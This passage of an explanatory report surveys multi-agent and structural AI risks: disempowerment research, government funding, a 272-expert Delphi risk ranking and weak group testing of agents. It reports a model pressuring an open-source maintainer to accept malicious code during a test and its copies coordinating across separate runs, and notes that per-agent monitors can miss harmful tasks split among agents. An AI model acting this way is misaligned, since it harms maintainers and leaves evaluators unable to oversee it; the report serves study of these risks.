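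The taxonomy covers only harm to a whole system or large parts of one, so it would exclude a small structural harm like the shortage of restaurant tables. Scenarios also can't show how likely any of these events is. Evidence from German petrol stations and many simulations supports the collusion pattern, whereas the welfare scenario is a warning about something that could happen.

### How could people keep their influence?

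In 2025 a researcher who co-wrote the disempowerment paper published a list of follow-up research projects. Many were small enough that a capable undergraduate could make useful progress in 10 to 20 hours. The projects included studying how property rights have broken down in the past, simulating hundreds of agents to see whether they can escape a bad equilibrium, and creating tests of how well a person and an AI work together. Such tests would give developers a reason to build AI that helps people instead of replacing them.

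According to the list, ending competition would not solve the whole problem. A world government strong enough to stop companies and countries from racing would still have officials who flatter their superiors, buy votes and build coalitions. A remedy for one danger can also make another worse. For instance, moving all advanced AI development into one national laboratory might end the race between companies but make it easier for a few people to seize power.

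The writer most wanted to develop indicators of lost human influence but was not working on them for lack of time. Such indicators would help test the disempowerment argument.

Several of the same researchers organised workshops on society after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The first, in Vancouver in July 2025, was about whether any stable arrangement of such a society would be good for people. A second followed in San Diego that December. Such workshops can bring economists and historians into a subject that AI researchers started, but they mostly produce arguments rather than measurements.

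### What governments pay for

Public money has gone mainly to resilience, testing and secure technology.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £8.5 million, announced in 2024 | Grants for research on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £50 million | Scaling Trust, a programme to help AI agents negotiate and coordinate securely |
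| Australian government | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Setting up an AI Safety Institute to test AI and advise the government |

These sums all cover more than structural risk. The British grants also fund work on deepfakes and cyberattacks, for example, and the Australian institute must address AI risks of every kind. The Australian government also published Reid and colleagues' framework, which is specifically about systems of several agents.

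ARIA's programme is the closest to the infrastructure that Chan and colleagues propose. If it succeeds, two companies' agents could make an agreement and check whether both sides had kept it. The companies would still need a reason to make the agreement, and better technology provides one only when both expect to gain.

The AI Security Institute also tests models itself, and in August 2026 it reported an accidental example of agents working together. According to Anderson, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a real attack during a cybersecurity test by pressing an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate test runs, which were meant to be independent, coordinated through public code repositories, and some used accounts that other copies had created. Evaluators who give agents internet access therefore can't assume that they are testing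 one agent at a time.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026, compares these risks with other dangers from AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous judgements over several rounds and can revise them after each round, once they have seen one another's answers and reasons.

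The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion.

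The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, companies and governments carry on as they are. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table shows the four risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5, if nothing changes | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
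| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Experts estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, compared with roughly two-fifths for the other three risks. The second scenario assumes that companies and governments make these efforts, but competition is a reason they might not, so the larger reduction doesn't necessarily mean that competition is easier to deal with. The 7% is an estimate of what precautions would achieve if people took them. The description of these efforts was also brief, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

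Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe, although 109 of the experts said they knew about them, compared with 68 for competition. All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and neither competition nor multi-agent risks were among the five chosen most often.

A cause can rank low and still be important. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Two of the experts said much the same about interacting agents. If competition led a company to release a model that helped someone build a weapon, an expert could count the result under competition, dangerous capabilities or weapons.

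The severity of a risk does not show where research would help most. The study did not cover how well any particular measure would work. Specialists judging which technical research is most promising have consistently ranked work on interactions between agents highly.

The experts mostly agreed that the main responsibility for nearly every risk lies with the developers of general-purpose models and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. The researchers conclude that those who could do most to prevent the harm have too little reason to do it, which makes much of the harm an externality. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that safeguards on models may not be enough for risks caused by competition or the replacement of workers, and suggests competition policy and labour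 protections as well.

Views differed on whether companies that supply computing power and networks should be held responsible for multi-agent risks. One expert argued that they should, because agents' requests pass through their systems and they could require proof of identity for sensitive requests. The researchers point out that the disagreement is about how much responsibility companies should bear for harms they contribute to only indirectly, so more data won't settle it.

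The probabilities deserve less weight than the rankings. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and experts tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of its employees are among the 188 co-authors. The researchers say the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation.

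### Too few tests of groups

Anderson found that developers' safety reports contain almost no tests of groups of agents. Testing one agent may reveal the same bad behaviour as a group test would, but it can't show how that behaviour would spread or what a group could do together. The monitoring methods Anderson knows of also examine each agent's actions separately, so they can miss a harmful task divided among several agents.

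Interactions between models are hard to test partly because there are so many possible groups. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before anyone varies the task or the rules. A developer has good reason to test teams of its own model, because it sells them, but less reason to test its model with competitors' models, because it would pay for the work while they shared the benefit. A public body or a charity could solve this collective-action problem by paying for the tests.

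Such tests don't need a large laboratory. Vaid ran most of the cheating experiments on models that anyone can pay to use. But funding for this kind of work is small compared with the industry's revenue. The Cooperative AI Foundation's original $15 million equals about 11 days of revenue for the smallest company covered by New York's frontier AI law.

According to Burnham, Slattery's next project is an AI Risk Index that will compare the practices experts recommend with what developers, other companies and governments do. This may give a better picture of where effort falls short.

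### Can AI companies study their own race?

AI companies have a conflict of interest when they study risks that their own competition creates, though the conflict is weaker for some questions than for others. If Anthropic discovers that its agents sabotage one another, it can fix the fault and sell a better product, whereas acting on a discovery that commercial pressure had made it release a model too early might reduce its revenue. The research by Anthropic and Google DeepMind described so far fits this pattern, because it covers agents and the rules for them but not how rivalry affects the companies' own decisions.

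Companies publish some unflattering results, such as Anthropic's researchers' findings on the ethics of Claude teams, but outsiders can't tell which results a company has withheld.

The usual defence is that only the companies have the necessary access, which is largely true of training. Anderson suspects that Anthropic, like OpenAI, trains agents to work under a coordinator, and says that confirming this would help show how easily such training makes agents defer to one another. Outsiders can't confirm it unless Anthropic provides the details.

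The defence is weaker for models already on sale, as Vaid's experiments show. It is also weaker for markets, since Assad and colleagues were able to study German petrol stations without help from a software company.

When a company publishes its reasoning, outsiders can at least challenge it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that a model may become misaligned only in certain situations. Anderson finds Anthropic's judgement of the present danger broadly reasonable, but thinks the company underestimates the chance that many agents would fail together. To settle that disagreement, someone would have to test large groups of agents in the settings where Anthropic uses them.

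Outside investigators also need the freedom to choose their own questions. OpenAI did not give METR and Redwood Research that freedom after the Hugging Face breach. A government institute can set its own agenda, but Britain's has relied on companies' voluntary cooperation to test models before release.
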